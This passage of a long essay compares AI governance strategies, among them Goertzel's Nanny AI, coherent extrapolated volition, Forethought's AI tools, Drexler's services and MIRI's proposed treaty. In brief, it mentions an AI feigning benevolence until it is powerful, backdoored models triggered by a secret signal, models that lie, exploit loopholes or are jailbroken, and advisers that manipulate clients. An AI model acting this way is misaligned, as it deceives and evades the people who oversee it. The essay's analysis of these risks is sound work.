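- strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance;
- an instruction to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals;
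- an instruction to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel admits he finds the idea odious, but he thinks the same of government and considers both necessary. His argument relies on the claim that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. But according to *Nanny AI*, a LessWrong entry on the proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

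Suppose building a friendly superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and 200 years of research would cut that to 2%. If building the Nanny carries a 3% risk, using it to gain the 200 years brings the total to about 5%, half the risk of a direct attempt. If the Nanny is nearly as risky to build, at 9%, the total is about 11%, and skipping it would be slightly safer.

Goertzel has a good answer to part of the objection. A Nanny that hardly modifies itself does not have to keep its goals intact through a million changes to its code. But it needs good goals to begin with, and he concedes that installing them could be a more serious problem if the designers only weakly understood how the AI represented things. He expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals that programmers could set, but today's neural networks are closer to the case that worried him.

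The Nanny is also not very mild, since Goertzel suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Turchin objects in *Narrow AI Nanny* that this is still a superintelligence and would not be easy to control. He looks instead at a worldwide surveillance state that uses narrower AI to predict and stop dangerous acts. That avoids building one superintelligence to prevent another, but it loses much of the inventiveness that made a superintelligent protector attractive. Somebody would also still have to run the surveillance state.

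### Cheap weapons and nuclear weapons

In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argues that new technologies with both peaceful and military uses are giving small groups unprecedented destructive power. Some scholars conclude that states should become a little less liberal and watch their citizens more closely. Torres replies that the spread of this power also undermines states by making them less able to enforce their laws. The only plausible escape Torres sees at present is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract". People would presumably give up the use of force to the AI in return for protection, as they do to the state in a traditional social contract. Torres treats this as a new reason for researchers to prioritize making superintelligence safe.

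The claim that dangerous capabilities will spread has some support. *AI and Cheap Weapons* compares weapons-capable AI with cryptography, which governments once controlled but which became widespread when computing became cheap, and argues that training such an AI will also become cheaper as algorithms improve. But technology becomes cheaper for the police too. Bostrom's estimate that close surveillance would cost $140 per person a year suggests that states could afford a great deal of it. Torres must therefore also show that attackers gain more than states do. This is plausible for pathogens, which spread by themselves, but less so for weapons that need large factories. The argument also creates a problem for the supersingleton, because if states cannot control small groups, they cannot easily stop one from building a hostile AI first.

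A more urgent version of the case is that human institutions make mistakes too often for a world with nuclear weapons to be safe. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and two months later some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. For about 25 years after the Cold War, trade and closer ties between national elites seemed to be making nuclear war less likely. Then power became more concentrated in Russia and China, and Russia invaded Ukraine.

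A superhuman AI might offer a way to end the nuclear danger without conquering anybody. It could predict events better than any government and propose better policies, and it would have no nation to favour. Countries that followed its advice might do so well that others copied them. Supporters argue that anyone who wants to ban such an AI because it is dangerous should offer another way to end the nuclear danger.

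The 81 years without a nuclear war since Nagasaki do not prove that the risk is low. Even if the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 44%. But a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong goals. If he is even roughly right, hurrying to build superintelligence to escape nuclear war would be a bad trade. The AI also might not be impartial. It would not be born into any nation, but a government or company would have chosen its goals.

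### A world government that never ends

The economist Bryan Caplan warns that a world government could itself be a catastrophe. Totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2005 that the best thing about these regimes is that the main ones did not last very long, and asked whether that was inherent or accidental.

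Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, guesses that there is a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left. He makes clear that these are guesses. On his figures, uniting the world under one government would end war between states but make such a regime about 250 times as likely as keeping the present number of countries would.

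Caplan was writing about governments run by people, and Goertzel argues that people are the problem. He says the idea that power corrupts is about human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue particular goals has no reason to become greedy. Bostrom also points out that a singleton need not be a dictatorship, and life under Yudkowsky's short list of background rules would be nothing like life under Stalin.

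Caplan's objection still holds in part, because these replies make tyranny less likely to arise from the AI's own corruption but would not shorten a tyranny that arose anyway. In his examples, the Soviet Union greatly reduced its killing after Stalin died, China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao died, and other countries defeated Hitler. An AI protector with stable goals would not die and leave a successor with different ideas, and no outside power could defeat it. The features that make it a reliable protector would therefore rule out all the ways these regimes ended or softened.

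### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The builders might also get the goals wrong without intending tyranny. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) describes a superintelligence whose values happen to include returns for the investors of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It would pay them forever, and the returns would grow as it spread through space at close to the speed of light. Testing might not reveal a more dangerous error. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an unsafe AI could imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it and prevent it from achieving its goals. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when he asks himself what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after switching on the Nanny.

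Indirect specification is the best reply to Yudkowsky's question of what people should do if they suspect that their own values are wrong. Arbital's entry suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have instructed it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would instead try to work out what the Greeks would have wanted after learning more and hearing better arguments. It would also look for outcomes that people would later regret, and change course before they happened. This protects people from many of the programmers' moral mistakes, as long as the extrapolation works.

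Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" check the extrapolation first. This broad-minded person would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. Ancient Greeks in this role might have rejected a good future because it contained too few heroic deaths, but if they had refused to look, an error in the program could have killed them all. Arbital's entry treats this as a trade-off between safety and the temptation to overrule the AI. As one possible approach, it suggests using a single judge of this kind and telling the programmers nothing more if the answer is no. This would prevent them from adjusting the future to their own taste, though the judge might still reject a good one.

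The proposal's safeguard for minorities turned out to have a serious flaw. Arbital's entry borrows a model of Bostrom's in which groups bargain and can concentrate their influence on what matters most to them. In 2023 Yudkowsky added that Thomas Cederborg had found the flaw. In the original version, if the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the expected value of failing to agree is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so the majority would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for not creating hell.

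People can still repair this flaw by choosing a different starting point for the bargaining, because nobody has switched the system on. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

An expiry date might limit the damage from errors of this kind. But the Nanny is also supposed to suppress threatening technologies, and a commenter on LessWrong's *Does Humanity Need an AI-Nanny?* points out that these would include the better AI due to replace it. Researchers would have to build and test prototypes while the Nanny was programmed to stop such work. The expiry date could also be less firm than it looks. Goertzel suggests that people could launch the Nanny again if they had not solved the problem after 200 years, and his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to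 Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny that prevents superintelligence for ever.

More fundamentally, nobody could force the AI to leave. It would have to leave because its own goals required it to, just as the Nanny would have to be willing to listen when told it had misunderstood its instructions. Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret the instruction to listen, too. These safeguards are part of the system they are meant to correct, so a bad enough error could also disable them. This objection applies to every version in which the AI becomes stronger than everybody else. None of the replies removes it, but they do make an uncorrectable error less likely, which may be enough if the alternatives are also dangerous.

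### Rule without consent

Setting up a Nanny would take either much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments or, in Goertzel's words, one party acting "without asking everybody else's permission". The cooperative route is hard to reconcile with the distrust that motivates the plan, because great powers that could agree to put an AI in charge of them all could probably also agree to control their weapons. Supporters can reply that agreeing once is easier than continuing to agree indefinitely. Goertzel expects leaders to cooperate more readily once they recognise the danger, and he wants an open, international and democratic project to build the Nanny. Acting without permission would give control of the world to whichever group built the Nanny first.

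Yudkowsky thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and one reason for extrapolating everybody's wishes is to give people nothing to fight over. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let an experiment decide, and Arbital's entry expresses the hope that people who disagree about morality could similarly agree on a procedure before they know its results. However, a commenter on Arbital points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. That would give the people best placed to build such an AI an incentive to build a different one.

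The entry also departs from equality by suggesting a veto for the project's contributors, in case most of humanity turned out to want something terrible, such as a world where people could own conscious artificial beings as slaves. The AI would extrapolate the contributors' wishes, weighted by how much each had contributed. The contributors, whom nobody had given this power, could then reject the outcome that everybody's wishes had produced, though they could not rewrite it in detail.

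What people would agree to also differs from what they have agreed to. Yudkowsky thinks that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at judging what others would want and too ready to meddle in their lives. He does not apply the same standard to an AI, which might extrapolate much more reliably. The AI could therefore tell a person who objected to its rule that a wiser version of himself had accepted it, and he would have no independent way of checking.

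Lack of consent to a superintelligent protector is not a decisive reason to prefer the present situation, because nobody consented to living under the threat of nuclear war either. People who build dangerous technologies also do not ask permission from everybody they endanger. The objection is strongest against a protector that nobody could later refuse, and weaker against one that would shut down if people rejected it or leave after a fixed time.

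A protector also cannot help before it exists. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some dangers from rapid AI progress will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after it arrives, must also be in place beforehand. People would have to handle those dangers and make those agreements with existing institutions, or with help from much weaker AI.

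## The case for AI that strengthens human institutions

Some writers would leave people in charge and use AI to repair human institutions. They agree that institutions will probably fail without help, but they think the causes are specific enough to work on: governments misjudge dangers, cannot check one another's promises, and prepare too late. Software can forecast crises or screen DNA orders without having the power to govern people.

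Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make this case in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk today, but also as a source of tools for reducing it. They sort the most promising tools into those that help people foresee dangers, those that help people cooperate, and those that help people deal with a specific risk.

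### What the tools would repair

Institutions get only one chance to prevent an existential catastrophe, so early warning would help them a great deal. AI forecasters might provide earlier warning, and could also bring rivals' expectations closer together. Suppose two countries dispute resources worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $10 billion. If both think the first country has a 60% chance of winning, it expects to gain $50 billion from a war and the second expects to gain $30 billion, so both would do better by dividing the resources 60–40. But if the first puts its chance of winning at 80% and the second puts its own at 60%, they will demand at least $70 billion and $50 billion, which add up to more than the $100 billion available. A forecast that both trusted could make a bargain possible.

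Better judgement would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because each laboratory would be less likely to publish a dangerous method by mistake. Forethought also wants AI that checks facts, so people know whom to trust, and AI that helps with philosophy, so humanity avoids moral errors it might not notice until too late.

Tools for cooperation would help when countries all want an agreement but can't find one. Twenty countries can form over a million coalitions, far more than diplomats can consider, but an AI might work out what many of those coalitions would accept. It could also keep countries' negotiating limits secret. A country that admits how far it would compromise invites its rivals to demand exactly that, but if each country told only the AI, the AI could look for a deal that suited them all.

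AI could also make monitoring less intrusive. Bostrom's Panopticon records everybody and lets officers see the recordings. Under "structured transparency", an AI would report only signs of weapon-building. People would still have to accept being watched by a machine and trust whoever set its reporting rules.

Each of the remaining tools deals with one danger. AI could screen DNA orders for dangerous viruses and detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. It could also help companies protect their most powerful models from theft, which would make it easier for the leading developers to agree not to race. Forethought also hopes that AI will do much of the research on making AI safe. If that research speeds up as much as other AI research, safety methods might keep pace with the systems they have to control.

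### Inspecting a rival's data centres

Suppose two states would both accept a limit on the size of the AI systems they train. To check compliance, each would have to inspect the other's data centres, which also hold military plans and codebreaking work. A human inspector who saw enough to confirm compliance would see those secrets too, so both states refuse inspections. Neither believes the other's promise, so they race even though both would prefer the limit.

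Forethought suggests using an AI as the inspector. It might run on a sealed computer inside the data centre, read everything, and report only whether the state had kept to the limit. The two states could then erase the AI, which they cannot do to a human inspector's memory.

For example, suppose each state gains 3 if both keep to the limit and 1 if both race. If each state would lose 4 in secrets to human inspectors, the agreement would be worth −1 to each, less than the 1 from racing. If an AI inspector cut the expected loss to 0.5, the agreement would be worth 2.5, and both would sign.

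They would also need a reason to keep their word. Suppose a state gains 5 if it cheats without being caught. If the inspector catches cheating with probability *d*, and both states then go back to racing, cheating brings an average of 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. This is less than the 3 from complying whenever *d* is above one half. (The loss of secrets is the same either way, so it does not affect the comparison.) A mediocre inspector would therefore be good enough for an ordinary treaty. But if successful cheating gave a state a decisive advantage worth 100, the inspector would have to catch it about 98% of the time.

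The state under inspection must trust the inspection software not to leak. Its rival must trust the software to notice violations, and must also be confident that the data is genuine and that there is no second data centre. Restricting the software's report to a yes or no limits leaks, because even rigged software could then send out very little, but it doesn't stop someone from rigging the software to report compliance whatever it finds.

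In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who wrote the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophe prevention with Thornley, discussed how rivals might come to trust the same AI. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal, and he thinks it is currently very difficult to rule this out in a model from another country. Exchanging the code would help but would not be enough, since people have hidden deliberate flaws in publicly available code. Once the technology is mature, each state could train its own AI. Trust is harder to establish before then, when one state is well ahead and does not want to hand over the model its bargaining power depends on.

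Shulman suggests that the weaker state could use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger state's AI, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. That could work well for a forecast or a scientific claim. It is harder to check an arms inspector's finding that the host is complying, because the host wants to keep the evidence for that finding secret.

Somebody must also act when the inspector reports a violation. Forethought mentions that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some parts of a treaty themselves. AI enforcement would strengthen the treaty, but it would also give AI some of the power that this approach was supposed to leave with people.

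### Why a few months could matter

Most useful AI tools will probably arrive eventually, because somebody will want to sell them. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades. But it argues that when AI is advancing quickly, even a small change in timing could reverse the order in which a danger and its remedy appear.

If AI able to help design a pandemic virus arrived in 24 months, and AI that can reliably screen DNA orders for such viruses arrived in 27, the world would face the danger without the defence for three months. Bringing the screening forward by four months would close the gap. But as Forethought notes, a defence also has to arrive early enough for people to build on it. If DNA companies needed six months to install the screening, it would have to be ready by month 18, nine months ahead of schedule.

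How much anyone can speed up a tool depends on the market. Companies already have every reason to build the profitable ones, so extra effort might gain only a few weeks or months. Forethought thinks that many months or even years are possible for tools that companies neglect. Treaty verification is presumably one of these, since it has few customers and most of its benefit goes to people who would never pay for it. Forethought describes four levers:

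- Data and tests. Builders can collect examples of a task, such as past mistakes in decision-making, and write tests that measure how well an AI performs it.
- Software around the model. "Scaffolding" gives a general-purpose model the tools and procedures it needs for a particular job. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it could still help during a critical period.
- Computing power. As AI does more of the research, progress on each tool will depend on how much computing power companies and governments give it.
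- Adoption. A good tool is useless if nobody trusts it, so builders can improve its design, earn a reputation for it, and prepare institutions to use it.

Forethought claims that people can generally use these levers unilaterally. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that if some developers agree to slow down, others may take their place, but anybody who wants a tool to exist can build it. The ability to act alone, which causes harm in the unilateralist's curse, is an advantage here. Partly for this reason, Forethought suggests that around 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on this work now.

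The claim is right about building tools, but much less so about using them. One charity could write the software for an AI inspector, but two governments would have to let the inspector in. Similarly, a minister has to act on a pandemic forecast, though anyone can publish one. The unilateralist's curse also remains, since a builder who wrongly thinks a tool is harmless can go ahead without asking anyone.

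### Better advice for governments

Shulman is more hopeful that governments would listen. His example is COVID-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. Experts already knew that coronaviruses were dangerous, and he thinks spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. In his account, many of the later failures came from officials who were protecting themselves or did not understand what was happening below them. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news. The main American public health agency stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty. European governments haggled over vaccine prices and lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

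A trusted AI adviser would give leaders better information and change whom people blamed. An official who followed its advice would be partly protected from blame if things went wrong, while a politician who ignored advice that everyone could read would look much worse. Shulman thinks such advice could have an enormous political effect if even 5% of voters took it seriously. He also expects that rival parties would get the same answers from AIs they trained to predict accurately, much as scientists of different religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived.

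Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that politics is about power as well as understanding. A president's opponents could ask their own adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replies that most people would find this horrible, and that such tactics work only when voters blame the wrong party, which good AI would make less likely. He is less sure that everyone will want honest advice. Many people prefer news that flatters their side, and a ruling party could use AI to strengthen its members' loyalty until its leaders believed the propaganda. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, but he thinks AI could also make it much worse.

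COVID-19 is a favourable example because the harm came quickly and voters could feel it. An adviser whose job is to help a president win re-election might correctly tell him to ignore a danger that will probably not appear for thirty years. Better advice can show people how to get what they want, but governments neglect future generations partly because of what voters and politicians want. Shulman and Thornley's figures suggest that governments would spend far more on safety if they competently served just the citizens alive today, and good advisers might help them do that much.

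### Services without a single agent

The tools would have to become very capable without turning into a superintelligence that makes its own plans for the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that this is possible, because AI could reach superintelligent levels of ability as a large collection of services.

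LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as AI that does one task within fixed limits on results, resources and time. An agent, in contrast, pursues open-ended goals for as long as it can. A translation service could know more about language and the world than any human translator and still stop once it had translated the text.

In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine designs a better machine, which then takes over the design work. In Drexler's version, many specialised systems automate the tasks that make up AI research, so progress accelerates without any one system rewriting itself. People decide which new services to develop. Agents can still exist, but in a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler described them as useful products of the technology, not its centre. He has since proposed "open agencies", in which AI systems do much of the planning and the work under human guidance.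 He contrasts these with opaque, unitary agents.

An AI adviser trained to get good results may learn to manipulate its clients into the choices it can make look best. Drexler proposes training it instead to predict what would happen if the client chose each option. It can then list the benefits, drawbacks and risks without having anything to gain from the choice. He admits that competition may still favour AI systems that tell people what they like to hear.

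He also admits that such services could help malicious people, including people who want to build a dangerous agent. But that agent would appear in a world that already had superintelligent-level services, which people could use against it. This is an advantage over a world in which the first superintelligence faces only human opposition. It depends on the defenders having good services in time, so the order of development still matters.

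### Extortion, cliques and lock-in

Forethought concedes that tools that help people keep agreements can also help them make threats. Suppose a state threatens a war that would cost each side $10 billion unless its neighbour pays it $8 billion. The neighbour can refuse, because carrying out the threat would cost the state $10 billion too. But if the state could hand the decision to an AI that would certainly start the war, paying would be cheaper for the neighbour than refusing. Other states would then want to make such commitments first, and if two of them made incompatible ones, they would get a war that neither wanted.

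Forethought's other two worries are that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, since a coup is a coordination problem too, and that humanity could bind itself to a choice before it was wise enough to choose well. It offers no full solution to any of these problems. However, the tools can be separated to some extent. An inspector that reports on treaty compliance does not give anyone a way to make irrevocable threats, and states can write treaties that expire. People could therefore speed up verification and hold back on automatic enforcement, though nobody could be sure that others would show the same restraint.

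### Speeding up AI in general

Work on beneficial tools might also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Forethought answers that this depends on the tool. Negotiation software is far from the centre of AI research, so it would affect the overall pace of AI progress mainly by attracting investment, which speeds it up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which slows it down. Both effects are probably small.

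Automated safety research is different, because an AI that can design and run experiments on making AI safe can probably do much the same for making AI more powerful. Forethought accepts that people must then weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against what they could have done with the lost time. Automating safety research would leave safety researchers worse off if it saved them two years but brought superintelligence forward by three. This is awkward for the proposal, because the tool most directly relevant to the danger from AI is also among the most likely to increase it.

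### States that no longer need their citizens

Stronger institutions might not keep serving people, even if every tool worked as its builders intended. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states look after their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need them. States need workers to tax, soldiers to fight, and officials to carry out orders, and police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

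AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens' work without anybody planning it. About 60% of American GDP currently goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, although it was already one when it found the oil.

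AI advisers could be part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people still vote and parliaments still meet, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Such a state might have less crime and corruption than any today, but it could also predict and stop every protest. Repairing one part of society can weaken another. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Permanently losing the power to change this would be an existential catastrophe, even if people lived in comfort.

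Drexler claims that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people towards doing so, because firms and states that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't. Both could be right about different decisions. A government loses little by taking a week to think about a treaty, but an army that waits for a human to approve each shot may lose the battle. Even the government's decision on the treaty could become a formality if everything it knew about the treaty came from AI.

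*Gradual Disempowerment* also relies on a forecast about technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did much of the work, states would continue to need them.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend some AI tools themselves, including better forecasting, tools for collective bargaining, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They also consider taxes on AI revenue and laws that require human oversight, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind the others. Their objection therefore applies more to replacing the people who staff and fund a state than to using AI for arms inspection or forecasting. A government could use AI for both and still rely on its citizens for its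 army and revenue. To keep relying on them when its rivals could automate, it would probably need an agreement with those rivals and a way to check that they were keeping it.

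## The case for human restraint before superintelligence

Advocates of restraint want rival states to make an agreement of this kind now, to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to make it friendly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably.

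### Why it would not matter who won

People who want to race usually hope that a careful developer will win. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, on their book's website, that the makers' good intentions make no difference because modern training does not give an AI the goals they intend. They compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual that they neglected, whereas nobody understands today's AI systems well enough to write such a manual.

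*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but users can get round the refusals with cleverly worded prompts. Models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to stop them. If developers can't solve these problems, they seem unlikely to solve much harder ones before somebody builds a superintelligence.

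This is better evidence for doubt than for near-certain extinction, because a model that cheats on a programming task is very different from one that kills everybody. But the case for a halt doesn't require certainty. Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify halting.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) draws the line slightly differently and wants to close the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants more AI tools, including programs that excel at designing drugs but can do nothing else, and programs that help people govern. He therefore agrees with much of Forethought's programme. He also thinks that many of the dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. For example, a few companies could end up with most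 of the world's power, or a country that feared losing the race could attack the country in the lead.

### Security first, then reflection

Ord's strategy in *The Precipice* calls for restraint for reasons beyond survival. Once humanity has reached existential security and has little reason to hurry, he wants it to spend as long as it needs on a "long reflection" about what kind of future would be best before making choices that it can't reverse.

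Building an all-powerful protector now would require people to choose its goals before they had done the reflecting. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was meant to avoid this problem by having the AI do the reflecting for them. Aguirre's position is closer to Ord's. He allows that people may one day want AI systems that are more like "wise and powerful benefactors" than tools, but thinks humanity as a whole should make that choice deliberately, once it has the science and institutions to build such systems safely.

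Ord's sequence starts with the achievement that sceptics about institutions consider impossible. A halt on superintelligence would keep the later phases possible, but it wouldn't be enough for existential security, since the risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics would keep accumulating.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI used to have the opposite plan, which was to build a friendly AI itself. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky says that somebody has to build one, and that "'Someone' is us," as quoted in a comment on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, a funder, still treats it as a key question whether MIRI should mainly be thinking about building its own. Around 2015 or 2016, MIRI's researchers seem to have lowered their aim to an AI that would carry out a single pivotal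 act.

In the same discussion, a commenter posted a timeline of what happened next, produced with an AI research tool. According to the timeline, MIRI began a new and largely confidential research programme in 2017, reported limited progress in 2020, and had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research by the start of 2024. A machine-written history is weak evidence for exact dates, but this one quotes MIRI's own announcements and fits what Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum and has spent many hours with MIRI's researchers, remembers.

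MIRI changed course mainly because making AI friendly had turned out to be too hard to do in time. *Have we already lost*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, similarly says that ambitious technical safety research across the field has largely not paid off, while AI has advanced so fast that nobody can rule out that programming will be almost completely automated by 2028. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement still says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

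MIRI now thinks a treaty is the less hopeless of two very difficult projects, but this doesn't mean it has come to trust governments. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had complained that people in AI safety refused to compare the two. She wrote that they would spend years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, yet dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as wildly ambitious. She wanted them to apply the same standard of ambition to both, which seems fair.

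### Wei Dai's case against racing for safety

MIRI gave up its plan because the technical problem was hard. Dai, a cryptographer who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since 2004, thinks the plan would have been bad even if the problem had been easy.

A small team would have had to answer questions about the nature of morality on which philosophers still disagree, and then build its answers into the most powerful machine in the world. It would also have had to find every "illegible" safety problem, meaning one that is hard to notice or to explain to others. Dai points out that cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, invited the whole field to look for mistakes, and learned years later that a proof relied on a false assumption. A few people working quickly and in secret on a harder problem could not reasonably have been more confident in their work than cryptographers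 can be in such proofs. They would have been either too cautious to switch the machine on, which would have made the plan pointless, or reckless enough to switch it on anyway.

If they had succeeded, a handful of people would at some point have held power over everyone else. Dai thinks most of the world, if asked, would have refused to trust them with it.

Shulman had answered the worry about recklessness years earlier, in a comment that Dai quotes in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. He argued that a small team has the advantage of being able to stop and to abandon any design it can't show to be safe. Habryka thinks MIRI later did roughly this. That is some evidence of good faith, though abandoning research that isn't working is much easier than refusing to switch on a machine that seems to work.

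Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more serious objection. He says everybody already knew the plan was very bad, and its supporters only claimed that the alternatives were worse. He expects superintelligence to need good ideas more than huge amounts of computing power, so he thinks people can delay it but somebody will eventually build it. Like MIRI, a big international project would have to choose the machine's values, might miss hidden dangers, and would put its key staff in a position to seize power. He doubts it would do better than MIRI would have done in 2010, and suspects it would do much worse.

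If Byrnes is right that every possible builder has these faults, that is also a reason for everyone to hold off building for as long as possible. He and Dai therefore disagree mostly about how long a halt could last. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky hopes for an extra decade or two at most.

Dai also blames the plan for encouraging the race. Shane Legg learned of the idea of human-level AI from a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky's publicity may have sped up the race, but MIRI's intention to build an AI probably didn't. DeepMind took a very different technical approach and had little reason to fear that MIRI would succeed first.

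One commenter argues that nobody should build such an AI, but that if somebody is going to anyway, it may be right to build a safe one first. Dai rejects even this, because people tend to see themselves as careful and their rivals as reckless. Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him. Any number of developers could give the same reason, and each one who joined would make it more likely that the race would go ahead without the others.

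### How a halt would work

MIRI's governance team wrote its draft agreement partly because members of both houses of Congress had asked what legislation would help, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by just those two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years.

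The main rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in arithmetic operations:

| Training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of supervision |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of extra training for an AI that already exists | Banned |

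The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. To find these, police would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians.

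At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some computations to check that the owner had described them truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training an AI currently needs much faster connections than running one, so a data centre with slow cables could offer today's AI services but not train a successor.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce those processors. China is building its own supply chain, but that industry is also large and visible.

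The agreement would also ban research into more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways of spreading training over many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Countries that stayed out could not buy chips. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would first try diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means, presumably including sabotage or force. Abecassis compares the coalition to a military alliance of former enemies against a common threat. Force would be a questionable response to a nuclear-armed state, since an attack on its data centres could start a nuclear war.

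Aguirre's plan overlaps with this one but would begin with domestic regulation, much of which one country could adopt without waiting for a treaty. He wants governments to measure and cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Companies that build AI with all three of the properties he considers dangerous would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. Those that build more limited systems would get some legal protection.

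### Few chokepoints, and a selfish reason to comply

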